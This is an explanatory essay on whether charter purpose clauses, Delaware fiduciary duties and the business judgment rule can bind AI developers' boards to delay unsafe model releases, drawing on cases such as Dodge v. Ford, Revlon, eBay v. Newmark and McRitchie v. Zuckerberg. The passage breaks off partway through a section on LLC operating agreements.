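# Can a written corporate purpose bind an AI developer? Mission clauses, directors' duties and investor lawsuits

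## What is a corporate purpose clause, and whom do directors serve?

A corporate purpose clause is the part of a company's charter that states what the company exists to do. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document a company files with a state government. Most American companies keep the clause as broad as the law allows, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, have used theirs to commit themselves to benefiting humanity. Both are based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs what duties their directors owe and to whom. Both have also raised very large sums from investors, who mostly expect a return.

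Suppose such a developer has trained a new model, and its directors conclude from the test results that the model is not safe to release. Fixing it will take six months, a rival will reach the market first, and investors will lose billions of dollars. May the directors delay the release anyway? If the company's charter states a mission, must they delay it? Who, if anyone, could sue them over their choice: the investors who lost money, the people a release would endanger, or a state official?

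Boards already face milder versions of this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, welcomed the testimony but noted how little OpenAI had disclosed about when and why the committee stepped in. The case that matters here is a delay that costs the company money, and outsiders can't tell whether these delays did.

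### Who decides, and in which document

Shareholders own a company's stock and vote on a few major matters, above all who sits on the board. The directors run the company or oversee the people who do. Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts the "business and affairs" of every corporation under the board's direction. Officers, such as the chief executive, manage daily operations, and the board or the bylaws set the terms on which they hold office. One person can be both an officer and a director, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is.

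Shareholders cannot ordinarily order a board to release a model, but they can replace the board. By default, the holders of a majority of the voting shares may remove a director without giving a reason, which is a good part of why directors listen to them. A charter can change who holds that power, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this. OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the directors of the commercial company, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of Anthropic's directors.

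A promise about safety can sit in several kinds of document, and its strength depends heavily on who is able to rewrite it.

| Document | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Normally the board and the shareholders together, once the company has sold stock | Anthropic's public benefit purpose |
| Bylaws | The shareholders, and also the board if the charter gives it that power | Rules on the number of directors |
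| Contract | The parties, by agreement | OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general |
| Company policy | The board or management alone | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model is safe to release |

Bylaws may not contradict the charter, so a mission in the charter outranks them. The charter also works like a contract with the shareholders. According to Open Casebook's teaching materials on company law, later investors take their stock on the terms already in place. Anyone who bought Anthropic shares at the November 2026 stock market listing accepted the purpose clause with them, which makes it harder to complain later that they expected an ordinary company.

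Mottos and mission statements outside these documents are much weaker. Google featured "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto was not legally binding (Associated Press, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026). A nonprofit can also reword the mission statement on its tax return without amending its charter. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI changed the statement on its annual return six times in nine filings, and the last version dropped every reference to safety.

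### What directors owe

Directors are fiduciaries, meaning that the law requires them to act for others rather than for themselves. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's official guide, describes two duties, care and loyalty, that directors owe "to the corporation and its stockholders".

The duty of care concerns how directors make decisions. They must inform themselves of all material information and review it critically. Directors who approved a model's release without opening the safety team's report would risk breaching this duty. The bar for a lawsuit is high, though, because Delaware courts typically look for gross negligence, which means a drastic departure from what a careful person in the job would do.

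Loyalty concerns whose interests directors pursue. A director who votes for the delay because she owns stock in the rival is disloyal, even if the delay happens to be wise. According to the State of Delaware's guide, loyalty begins with keeping the company within its charter, so a purpose clause in the charter affects what loyalty requires. For an ordinary company, staying within the charter demands little beyond obeying the law, because the charter allows any lawful business. It demands more if the charter contains a real mission. But the guide also tells directors to look for the legal and ethical course that produces "the best outcome for the corporation's stockholders", and it does not address a charter that names humanity as well.

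Most disputes never get that far because of the business judgment rule. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest in a decision, and they make it in good faith and with due care, the court will not second-guess it, even when it turns out badly. The rule would generally protect a board that studied the tests, heard from both the engineers and the finance staff, and chose to wait, even if the flaw proved trivial and the rival took the whole market. It would equally protect a board that followed the same process and released the model.

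Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code allows a corporate charter to include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Under such a clause, directors who merely skimmed a safety report before approving a release would personally owe nothing. Directors who read the report, understood that the release would break the law and approved it anyway would not be protected, because the clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing illegality. The clause also limits only damages, so a judge can still order a board to do something or to stop.

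Shareholders enforce these duties by suing. In a direct suit, a shareholder sues over a wrong to herself, such as the company preventing her from voting. In a derivative suit, she sues on the company's behalf, usually against its directors, and any damages go to the company. An investor angry about the lost billions would usually have to bring a derivative suit, because the delay hurt the company and her shares fell only as a result.

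A plaintiff first needs standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim. A shareholder can have standing to bring a derivative suit, but a chatbot user who owns no stock does not, even if she has good reasons to fear the new model. She is a stakeholder, meaning someone the company's conduct affects.

### What the developers wrote

Delaware requires every charter to state the company's business or purposes, but the requirement is nearly empty because section 102(a)(3) lets a company write only that it may engage in "any lawful act or activity". Article III of the charter filed by Google's parent company, Alphabet (2022), contains only that formula.

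Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, has a mission to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, which the law professor Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, traces to the laboratory's website. Article III does not require Alphabet's directors to pursue that mission or to maximise profit. It sets out what the company may do but not for whose benefit, so that question has to be answered elsewhere in the law.

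The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, lists Google DeepMind and Meta as ordinary for-profit companies. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns.

Elon Musk's xAI was incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary company, and its founders turned it into a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, a month later. In May 2024 xAI amended its charter again and ended that status. The public apparently did not notice for a year, and xAI was still describing itself as a Nevada benefit corporation in its litigation against OpenAI as late as May 2025.

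According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, the company's purpose is to benefit humanity in the long term through the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The wording has changed a little. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked through copies of the company's earlier charters and found that the stated goal in 2021 was humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

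OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or surpasses people in every area, benefits all of humanity. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) to have the same mission as its nonprofit.

The two clauses would place different demands on a board, though they sound alike. Anthropic's describes an activity of the company, and someone could at least try to measure a decision to release a model against the word "responsible". OpenAI's describes a state of the world, which other people might bring about. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) concludes that the mission might in some circumstances require OpenAI to stop competing. A clause about developing and maintaining AI would be hard to read that way. But almost any strategy fits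 a mission as broad as OpenAI's, including releasing the model quickly so that more people can use it.

OpenAI's charter also requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this among the commitments that the state's attorney general obtained before agreeing not to oppose the company's restructuring. Anthropic's directors balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit. The cover of the company's prospectus describes no rule that puts the mission first on safety and security issues.

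The "OpenAI Charter" is a statement of principles on the company's website, not a charter in the legal sense. It is the source of the often repeated line that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, doubts that a duty so broad can constrain anyone. The Charter's best-known promise is to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the PBC legally, and it isn't there. The promise still has some force because OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general that the PBC would use these principles to carry out the mission, so it belongs in the contract row of the table rather than the charter row.

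### Permission and obligation

A purpose clause might permit directors to sacrifice profit for the mission, which would give them a defence if investors sued over a delayed model release. Or it might require them to make that sacrifice, which could give somebody a claim if they released the model anyway. Much of the public discussion confuses permission with obligation, and the companies' own descriptions don't always make the difference clear.

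Anthropic has told the public that Delaware law "expressly permits" a PBC's directors to balance profit against the public benefit, and that this gives its board "legal latitude". The prospectus goes further, describing the company as "required to balance" the two. But this obligation is weak because it doesn't dictate which side should prevail. Directors who weighed a model's dangers against billions in profit and then released it would still have met this requirement.

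Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer for the company, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. In his view, this would have been true even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. A public benefit charter is supposed to permit directors to refuse such an offer for that reason.

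A clause needs stronger wording to oblige directors to put the mission first. Before the restructuring, Not For Private Gain warned the attorneys general that a PBC's directors would have no primary duty to OpenAI's mission unless the certificate of incorporation changed the default. The rule on safety and security changes that default, within its limits. In the case of the unsafe model, the directors could not consider the billions, but they would still have to judge what the mission requires. The rule does not expressly cover other decisions in which money and mission conflict, such as lobbying, and as of September 2026 OpenAI had not published how it interprets "safety and security".

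A purpose clause can fail either as a permission or as an obligation. Permission is useless if directors never want to use it, and Lévesque argues that this is the case at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have quite different legal structures but all end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interest. Kolter's two delays are only slight evidence against that while we don't know how much they cost. The value of an obligation depends on who can enforce it. The investors in the example have money at stake and can have standing to sue, whereas most of the people the model endangers own no shares.

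How much a permission adds also depends on how much freedom directors have without it. If the board of an ordinary company like Alphabet could lawfully hold back an unsafe model at a cost of billions, a mission clause gives Anthropic's board little extra protection.

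## Must directors of an ordinary company put shareholders' returns first?

Under Delaware law, the directors of an ordinary company must try to increase its long-term value for its shareholders, and they may look after other people only as a means to that. But judges rarely enforce this duty against a board that has made an honest business decision. A company like Alphabet therefore has a lot of room to hold back a dangerous model, provided its directors don't announce that they expect shareholders to lose by it.

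Delaware judges distinguish the standard of conduct (what directors ought to do) from the standard of review (the test a court applies when somebody sues). Laster (2024) relied on this distinction in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a ruling for the Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes in Delaware. The most lenient standard of review is the business judgment rule. When directors resist a takeover, judges usually apply "enhanced scrutiny", which requires the directors to show that they acted reasonably and for a proper corporate reason. Directors who are on both sides of a deal generally have to prove that it was entirely fair.

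A charter like Alphabet's, which permits any lawful business, does not change the directors' duty. Laster explained that in Delaware usage, a company's "purpose" is what it sets out to do, which might once have been building a toll road. Fiduciary duty determines whose benefit the company must serve, and judges have defined that duty case by case.

### Ford's dividends and Wrigley's lights

The best-known case is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (Ostrander, 1919), from Michigan. Henry Ford controlled the Ford Motor Company, and the brothers John and Horace Dodge owned a minority of its shares. By 1916, the company had a surplus of almost $112 million and held nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds. Ford decided to end special dividends and pay only the regular ones, worth $1.2 million a year. He wanted to double the factory, build a smelter and sell cars at $360 when buyers would have paid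 $440. The lower price alone would cost the company at least $48 million a year.

The Dodges sued. Ford had a decent commercial defence. According to the written answer reproduced in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, the company had cut prices almost every year, had prospered by doing so and was far behind on its orders. But Ford also said he wanted "to spread the benefits of this industrial system to the greatest possible number", and his testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money.

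Ostrander, writing for the Michigan Supreme Court, answered that a company like Ford's exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors could choose how to pursue that purpose but could not change it. He wrote that a company might build a hospital for its workers but could not adopt a "general purpose and plan to benefit mankind at the expense of others". His reasoning is an obstacle for anyone hoping to run an ordinary company for the benefit of humanity.

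The court's decision was much milder than its language. The trial judge had ordered a dividend of about $19.3 million and had also forbidden the smelter and any further expansion. Ostrander's court upheld the dividend but lifted both bans, reasoning that "judges are not business experts" and that companies often have to plan far ahead. Ford could therefore build his factory despite his philanthropic motives. The court hardly needed the famous passage to justify the dividend, because the company could have paid for the whole expansion at once and still had nearly $30 million left.

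Rhee (2023), in *The Neoliberal Corporate Purpose of Dodge v. Ford and Shareholder Primacy*, argues that the case was an ordinary dispute about a controlling shareholder mistreating a minority, and that the passage on profit was unnecessary. Rhee's citation study found that courts made little use of the case over the next century, while law reviews cited it 1,145 times, mostly after 1980. Unkovic (2020), in *When Dodge v. Ford meets Ben & Jerry's*, calls the common reading of the decision an "unfortunate misinterpretation". Michigan precedents don't bind Delaware judges, but Laster quoted the passage on profit in 2024 as a plain statement of directors' duties, so it has more influence than the citation counts suggest.

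In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), half a century after *Dodge*, an Illinois appeals court rejected a similar complaint. A minority shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball team had sued because Philip Wrigley, who controlled the team, refused to install lights for night games. Other teams played at night and drew bigger crowds. Wrigley allegedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood around the stadium.

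Wrigley's position sounds at least as unbusinesslike as Ford's plan, but the judges themselves suggested business reasons for it, such as that a declining neighbourhood might put off spectators or reduce the value of the team's property. They did not decide whether Wrigley was right, which they called "beyond our jurisdiction and ability" (quoted in Rhee). Since the shareholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest, his case could not go to trial. The decision means that a shareholder can't win simply by showing that a more profitable alternative existed and that a director had other concerns besides profit. It doesn't establish that directors may sacrifice a company for the benefit of its neighbours.

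### When the company is for sale

Directors have much less freedom once they decide to sell the company. The Delaware Supreme Court case *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), which Laster retells in detail, began when Pantry Pride made a hostile bid for Revlon, the cosmetics maker. As part of its defence, Revlon's board gave shareholders notes, a form of debt, in exchange for some of their shares. The notes later fell in value, which angered their holders.

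The bidding rose from $47.50 a share to $56.25, and Pantry Pride announced that it would top any offer from its rival, the investment firm Forstmann Little. The board nevertheless signed a $57.25 deal with Forstmann designed to end the auction. In return, Forstmann promised to support the price of the notes.

The court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. Once they decided to sell Revlon, they became "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders", and the noteholders were entitled only to what their contract gave them. An AI developer's directors in the same position could not accept a lower bid just because they trusted that bidder more with the technology, unless the company's legal form changed their duties, as it does for a public benefit corporation.

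*Revlon* also allows the board of a company that is not for sale to consider other groups "provided there are rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders". A board can pay its staff well or spend heavily on safety if it can connect the expense to the company's value. But it can't treat the interests of staff or the public as ends in themselves.

The decision also does not require directors to sell whenever somebody offers a good price. In *Airgas* (2011), the Court of Chancery let a board block a bid well above the market price because the directors believed, in good faith and after a reasonable investigation, that the company was worth more in the long run. Twitter's directors could hardly have made the same argument against Elon Musk's offer, given their own advisers' valuation.

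### Craigslist and the meaning of "Inc."

The directors of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, lost a case even though they were not selling the company. It had about 34 employees and charged only for job advertisements in some cities and for apartment listings in New York. In 2004 eBay bought 28.4% of it for $32 million. Of that, $8 million each went to the founder, Craig Newmark, and the chief executive, James Buckmaster, who owned the remaining shares.

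eBay launched a competing site in the United States in 2007, as its contract allowed. Newmark and Buckmaster responded with three measures, which Chandler (2010) reviewed in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* for the Court of Chancery. They staggered the elections to the board, so that eBay could no longer choose a director on its own. They offered new shares on terms that eBay was bound to dislike, and its stake fell to 24.9% when it declined. They also adopted a poison pill, a device that dilutes the holding of anyone who buys more than a set share of the company. This one stopped eBay from buying more stock and from selling its stake as a single block.

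The two men defended the pill as a way to protect the site's culture. They argued that after their deaths, eBay might buy shares from their heirs and abandon public service for profit. Chandler was not persuaded that this was their motive when they adopted the pill. He found that they had wanted to punish eBay for competing. He added that the pill would do little for the culture, because the two men could protect it themselves while they were alive and in control.

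People still cite the case because Chandler went further. Newmark and Buckmaster had proved that they sincerely believed Craigslist should not try to maximise shareholders' wealth. Chandler said he admired their wish to serve the community, but they had chosen a for-profit company and taken millions of dollars from an outside shareholder. Their duties included promoting the company's value for its shareholders, and "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that". If they had been the only shareholders affected, nobody could have objected.

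Chandler cancelled the poison pill and the share offer. He left the staggered board in place, although it cost eBay its seat, because he reviewed it under the business judgment rule. He also did not order Craigslist to charge for more advertisements. Under that rule, he wrote, the court would not question a rational view that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular culture would eventually benefit shareholders. Free listings are easy to defend in this way because they attract the people paying advertisers want to reach. But Newmark and Buckmaster made no serious attempt to show that their refusal to charge for more of the site benefited shareholders.

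### Meta and the wider economy

In the Craigslist case, an investor objected that the directors cared too little about profit. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, made the opposite complaint when he sued Mark Zuckerberg and the rest of Meta's board for pursuing the company's profits at the expense of everyone else, including most of its own shareholders.

McRitchie started from the fact that sensible investors diversify. Institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and many held stakes across the whole market. If Meta earns more by damaging teenagers' mental health or spreading vaccine misinformation, other people and companies bear the costs, and an investor who owns a slice of everything may lose overall even as Meta's shares rise. He concluded that directors who owe duties to shareholders must take account of these losses. He noted that Meta's board had cited $5 billion of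 spending on safety, while the company had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021 alone.

Laster dismissed the suit before trial. He held that directors owe duties to their own company's shareholders only as owners of its stock. No Delaware decision had said so outright, because everyone had taken it for granted, but several depended on it. In *Revlon*, for example, many of the noteholders were probably still shareholders, and the court did not let the board favour them as noteholders. If directors may not put a shareholder's interests as a lender first, it's hard to see why they must protect her interests as an owner of other companies.

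The argument matters for AI because the worst harms from a model might fall almost entirely outside the company that built it. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole stock market has good reason to fear a catastrophe that one developer's profits could never make up for. After *McRitchie*, the fund can't bring a fiduciary claim on that basis against the board of an ordinary Delaware company. Laster thought regulation was the right way to address harms to outsiders, partly because Delaware has little power to impose such rules through company law, since businesses that dislike them can incorporate in another state.

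But Laster rejected McRitchie's description of directors' existing duty. It doesn't oblige them to ignore society. Directors who turn their company into a "pariah" by repeatedly or seriously harming the economy, he wrote, will not create lasting value for its shareholders, so they can and should consider such harm. They should also plan for the long term, because the law presumes that a company will last forever and that shareholders have committed their money permanently. A board that wants to be careful therefore already has most of the legal freedom it needs.

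Directors also breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly break the law to make money, even if the shareholders gain. Some economists have argued that a company should break a regulation whenever the gain exceeds the likely fine. Laster said that this argument might pass in an economics course but fails under Delaware corporate law.

### Why directors seldom lose

Together, the cases strictly limit the aims directors may pursue but give them wide discretion over their methods. Under the business judgment rule, a board doesn't have to prove that a cautious decision will be profitable. A judge will inquire no further if the directors honestly believe the decision serves the company's value and a rational person could believe the same.

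A footnote in *McRitchie* illustrates how much discretion directors have. Before selling one of its businesses for roughly $700 a share, a company used a contractual right to buy out its retired employees at $162.46 a share, which left about $60 million more for the remaining shareholders. The retirees sued and lost. Laster commented that the business judgment rule would equally have protected the directors if they had let the retirees keep their shares, provided they believed that treating retirees well would make current staff work harder and stay longer. The directors would not have had to show that the extra loyalty was worth $60 million.

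Safety spending is at least as easy to justify. A harmful release could bring lawsuits, drive away business customers, provoke regulators or make good engineers leave, and any of these could cost more than a delay. Directors can't reliably estimate these risks, but judges can't either, which is why courts defer to directors under the rule.

Directors mostly get into trouble when they give up the argument that their decision will benefit shareholders in the long run. Ford's lawyers had a business case for lower prices, but he undermined it by talking like a philanthropist. Newmark and Buckmaster could have argued that free listings were the source of Craigslist's success, but they told the court that maximising shareholders' wealth was not the company's purpose. The directors in *Revlon*, by contrast, could no longer make the argument, because shareholders who are about to be bought out for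 cash have no long-term interest in the company.

Directors have some reason to keep quiet about their motives. A board that delays a model purely out of concern for the public has every reason to write "long-term value" in its minutes, so outsiders can't learn much about its real priorities from its explanation. But the board can't safely make that explanation up, because directors must sincerely believe it, and emails or testimony can show that they didn't.

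### Strine against Stout

Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether any of this amounts to a requirement to put shareholders first. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, says it does. In *The Dangers of Denial* (2015), which Laster quotes at length, Strine wrote that within the limits of their discretion "directors must make stockholder welfare their sole end", and may consider other interests only as a means to it. He thought that pretending otherwise distracted the public from the regulation and changes to company law that would actually protect workers and the environment.

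Lynn Stout, a law professor, thought that managers chose to maximise shareholder value and that the law did not require it. In *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* (2008), she argued that the case's passage on profit was a judge's aside in an old decision from outside Delaware, and that Delaware courts enforce nothing like it except in the rare case of a *Revlon* sale. On her account, shareholders' returns are at most a default aim, and directors have wide discretion to pursue others.

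Stout's account fits the results of most of the cases. Wrigley was allowed to keep his stadium unlit, Ford to build his factory, and Airgas's board to turn down a high price. Her account fits the courts' reasoning less well, since even *Revlon*, when it discusses companies that are not for sale, requires some benefit to shareholders. The Craigslist decision, which came two years after Stout's article, is a real problem for it. Nobody was selling the company, yet Chandler held that its directors could not use a poison pill to defend a strategy that openly rejected maximising shareholders' wealth. One possible reply is that he was applying enhanced scrutiny to directors who were acting out of spite, but he gave the lack of a proper corporate purpose as a separate legal ground.

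The two accounts give different answers when a director admits to sacrificing shareholder value. Suppose she testifies that a decision will make shareholders permanently poorer and that she voted for it because it was right. For Stout this falls within her discretion, but for Strine it is a breach of loyalty. The Delaware cases since 2010 support Strine. In *McRitchie*, Laster described the duty in nearly Strine's words, although a trial court's decision could not have changed the law on the point.

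Rhee contends that shareholder primacy only became established in American law in the 1980s, as part of a political turn towards free markets, and that it could fade as that era ends. Laster traces directors' duties to shareholders back to New York decisions of the early nineteenth century and thinks those duties have barely changed since. Rhee may be right about the politics, but a board deciding today whether to release a model has to work with the law Laster describes.

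### A delayed model at Google or Meta

Suppose Alphabet's directors learn that Google DeepMind's newest model gives dangerous help to people who want to make weapons, so they postpone its release for six months, which costs billions. An investor who sued under Delaware law would very probably lose. The directors could argue that a disaster might lead to legal claims and damage Google's other businesses, and no judge would weigh those risks against the lost revenue. The law also presumes that a company is permanent, and six months is short by that standard.

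The argument weakens as the harm becomes more remote from the company. According to the news reports that McRitchie relied on, a change Meta made to Facebook's algorithm increased engagement, while its own staff warned that it was making the site angrier. If a model did that kind of damage slowly and in ways nobody could trace to its developer, directors might honestly conclude that releasing it was better for shareholders even in the long run. If they held it back anyway, they would be close to Newmark and Buckmaster's position. An exculpation clause might not protect them from paying damages, because people who deliberately pursue the wrong objective may be acting in bad faith, as Laster observed when Meta's directors invoked their clause.

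A board would find it harder to defend giving up on advanced models altogether than delaying them. It might still be able to if it sincerely believed that the technology would ruin the company along with everyone else. The board would then be protecting shareholders too, and the business judgment rule doesn't require that belief to be correct.

At Meta, Zuckerberg would in practice make the decision. When McRitchie sued, Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of the company's stock but controlled a majority of the votes, because insiders' shares carry ten votes each. Other shareholders could not replace the directors for delaying a model or rushing one out.

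Nothing in these cases would require either board to wait. The business judgment rule protects a release as much as a delay, and *McRitchie* would count against a shareholder who objected on behalf of the public. The directors would lose the choice between releasing and waiting only if a statute prohibited the release, because going ahead would then breach their duty of loyalty, however much money the model would make.

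## Can an ordinary company's founding documents put a mission above profit?

An ordinary Delaware corporation's charter can limit what the company does, and a court can enforce the limit. No Delaware court has decided whether the charter can order directors to put a mission ahead of shareholders' returns. A limited liability company (LLC), whose owners arrange most of its affairs by contract, can put a mission first. OpenAI's commercial arm was an LLC until 2025, and its operating agreement ranked the mission above profit.

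### When charters named one business

Founders could not always choose their own purpose clause. For centuries a ruler or legislature created each corporation by a separate act and specified its purpose. *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause* (Pollman, 2021) gives the example of the monastery of Rebais, whose charter of 625 committed its monks to pray for the church and the king. After independence, American states chartered businesses the same way. Most of those chartered before 1800 provided canals, turnpikes, bridges or other local services, often with a monopoly or the right to set tolls.

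Lawyers of the time saw this as a bargain. *Changing Corporate Purpose* (2026) quotes an 1832 treatise that called public benefit a "sufficient consideration" for corporate privileges, meaning that the public got something in exchange for them. But the article also cites the historian Eric Hilt, who points out that some early corporations were simply manufacturers, so even then not every company served the public.

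Courts enforced the purpose clause through the doctrine of ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers". If a canal company opened a bank that its charter did not authorize, its shareholders could ask a court to cancel the bank's transactions, which the court might treat as void from the start. The state could also revoke the charter of a company that abused or neglected its purpose. Many shareholders wanted strict limits because they were also customers, such as farmers who had bought canal shares in order to ship their grain.

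### "Any lawful business"

Many politicians used special charters to reward friends and block competitors. States gradually replaced these charters with general laws that let anyone form a company by filing the right papers. Connecticut's 1837 law covered manufacturing, mining, quarrying and "any other lawful business". By 1875 such laws usually covered all lawful businesses, with exceptions such as banks and railroads.

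Companies also pushed for broader clauses. The Pennsylvania Railroad's charter covered only rail transport within Pennsylvania, which was a serious obstacle to building a national network. According to Pollman, the railroad persuaded the legislature to charter a holding company with general business purposes, and used it to buy lines in other states. By then investors had less reason to object, because more of them wanted only a profit and didn't mind which business it came from.

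Once a charter permitted any lawful business, almost nothing a company did could be ultra vires (beyond its legal powers). Pollman finds that judges stopped asking whether directors were pursuing the stated purpose and began asking whether they were serving the company and its shareholders. The change may have been more gradual than this suggests, since Laster found duties to shareholders in decisions from the early nineteenth century. But it helps explain why Alphabet's charter has so little bearing on its directors' duties.

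The word "lawful" still places some limits on directors. Pollman connects it with the rule that Delaware directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor whether their company obeys the law. If a statute restricted dangerous models, Alphabet's directors would breach their duty of loyalty by not trying to set up a system to check compliance, even though their charter contains no mission.

### What is left of ultra vires

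Delaware has kept a reduced version of the ultra vires doctrine in section 124 of its company law, which FindLaw's *Effect of lack of corporate capacity or power; ultra vires* reproduces. A company's act is no longer invalid merely because the company had no power to do it, so a customer can sign a contract without checking the charter. But a shareholder can still ask a court to stop the act. The company, or shareholders suing on its behalf, can seek damages from the directors responsible. The attorney general can ask a court to stop the unauthorised business or dissolve the company.

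If an AI developer's charter forbids military work and the company licenses a model to an army anyway, a shareholder could ask a court to cancel the licence. The court could do so only if the army was a party to the case and the judge thought cancellation fair. The army might then receive compensation for its losses, but not for expected profits.

A shareholder who waits too long to sue may be unable to undo an act that violates the company's charter. In *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority v. Volgenau* (2012), the plaintiff argued that a merger had violated the charter but had not sought an order to stop it. According to Widener Law's blog and *Court Of Chancery Clarifies Ultra Vires Statute*, by the law firm Morris James, the Court of Chancery held that section 124 barred any challenge to the merger itself, but it let the claim that the directors had breached their fiduciary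 duties go ahead. Releasing a model is even harder to reverse than a merger, particularly if the developer lets people download it, so a shareholder would need to learn of the plan and sue before the release.

### Limiting what the company may do

All this is useful only if the charter contains a limit, and Delaware law allows one. Under section 102(a)(3) of the Delaware Code, a standard company's purposes include every lawful activity "except for express limitations, if any". Section 102(b)(1) lets a charter limit the powers of the company and its directors. An AI developer's founders could therefore use the charter to forbid the company to release any model that fails a particular safety test. Directors who broke that rule could not defend the release as an honest business decision, because they would have had no power to make it.

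The founders would not have to write the whole test into the charter. Section 102(d) allows most provisions to depend on outside facts, including "a determination or action by any person or body", if the charter clearly explains how those facts affect the provision. For example, the founders could make each release conditional on an independent laboratory's approval. They could also refer to the company's own safety framework, but management might then loosen the limit by rewriting the framework.

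A charter can also change how the board votes. Under section 102(b)(4), it can require more directors than usual to approve any corporate action. If releasing a frontier model required the votes of five out of six directors, two cautious directors could block it. Nobody would need to settle what "benefiting humanity" means, though those two directors would still owe the same fiduciary duties as the other directors.

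Precise limits have the same drawback that led businesses to give up their old purpose clauses. Pollman notes that nineteenth-century courts had to read charters very closely and often reached inconsistent results, while companies struggled to enter new lines of business. AI changes much faster than railways did. A test that is sensible today might, in two years, miss the main danger or block products that have turned out to be harmless, and the board could not correct it alone.

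### Ranking the mission above profit

A clause might instead require directors to put the mission first whenever it conflicts with profit. Such a clause would adapt better to new technology, but its legal basis is weaker because it changes whose interests the directors serve as well as what the company may do.

The best authority for such a clause is Laster's opinion in *McRitchie*. Although he refused to change directors' duties himself, he wrote that Delaware law "empowers corporate planners to tailor director duties" in the charter, and he discussed purpose clauses and limits on directors' power as ways to do so. He also wrote that a limited purpose clause "effectively modifies the orientation of the directors' fiduciary duties" (quoted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value*). He had taken a similar view in *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P.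 v. Rich* (2023), a Delaware Court of Chancery case about investors who had promised in advance not to sue. Morris James summarises that decision as finding that fiduciary duties can be adjusted more than lawyers commonly recognise.

On this reading, section 102(b)(7) does not rule out a mission-first clause. The section bars a charter from excusing directors from damages for disloyalty, but the rest of the charter helps to determine what loyalty requires. Directors who followed such a clause would be doing what the shareholders had agreed to when they bought their stock, so they would not be disloyal.

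Opponents could start with section 102(b)(1), which allows only provisions that are "not contrary to the laws of this State". The duty of loyalty is Delaware law, even though judges developed it. Section 102(b)(7) describes it as a duty "to the corporation or its stockholders", and the protection in that section would achieve little if the charter could redefine loyalty to let directors ruin the shareholders for humanity's benefit. Even the *New Enterprise Associates* decision accepted that a company can't adjust directors' duties so far that the directors stop being fiduciaries.

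The existence of public benefit corporations also counts somewhat against the permissive reading. Delaware's legislature would have had less reason to create a special company form if any charter could already tell directors to serve the public. But this isn't conclusive, because legislatures sometimes offer a ready-made version of something lawyers could already draft themselves.

Laster also stopped short of approving a mission-first clause. CLS Blue Sky Blog points out that his comments on duties and shareholder wealth were obiter dicta, meaning that the decision did not depend on them and later judges need not follow them. His main example was a charter that redirects duties towards diversified shareholders. They are still shareholders, even if the directors would be protecting their other investments, so a clause that puts humanity first goes considerably further.

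A court would very probably uphold a charter that narrows the company's business. It might also uphold one that ranks the mission above profit, especially if every investor had bought shares on those terms and the directors gained nothing personally. Founders who want certainty have good reason to choose another legal form.

### OpenAI's operating agreement

An LLC avoids most of this difficulty. Its owners, called members, sign an operating agreement that largely replaces a charter and bylaws. The policy of Delaware's LLC statute, as reproduced on FindLaw, is to give "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". Section 18-1101(c) lets the agreement expand, restrict or eliminate the duties, including fiduciary duties, of whoever manages the company.

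Investors still have some protection. *Contracting Away Fiduciary Obligations In Delaware LLCs And Limited Partnerships* (Securities Law Blog, 2009) explains that the agreement cannot remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which stops one party from unfairly defeating the bargain in a way the contract doesn't address. *Chancery Addresses Whether LLC Agreement Modified or Eliminated Fiduciary Duties* (Morris James) adds, drawing on a 2021 case, that the words eliminating a fiduciary duty must be "plain and unambiguous".

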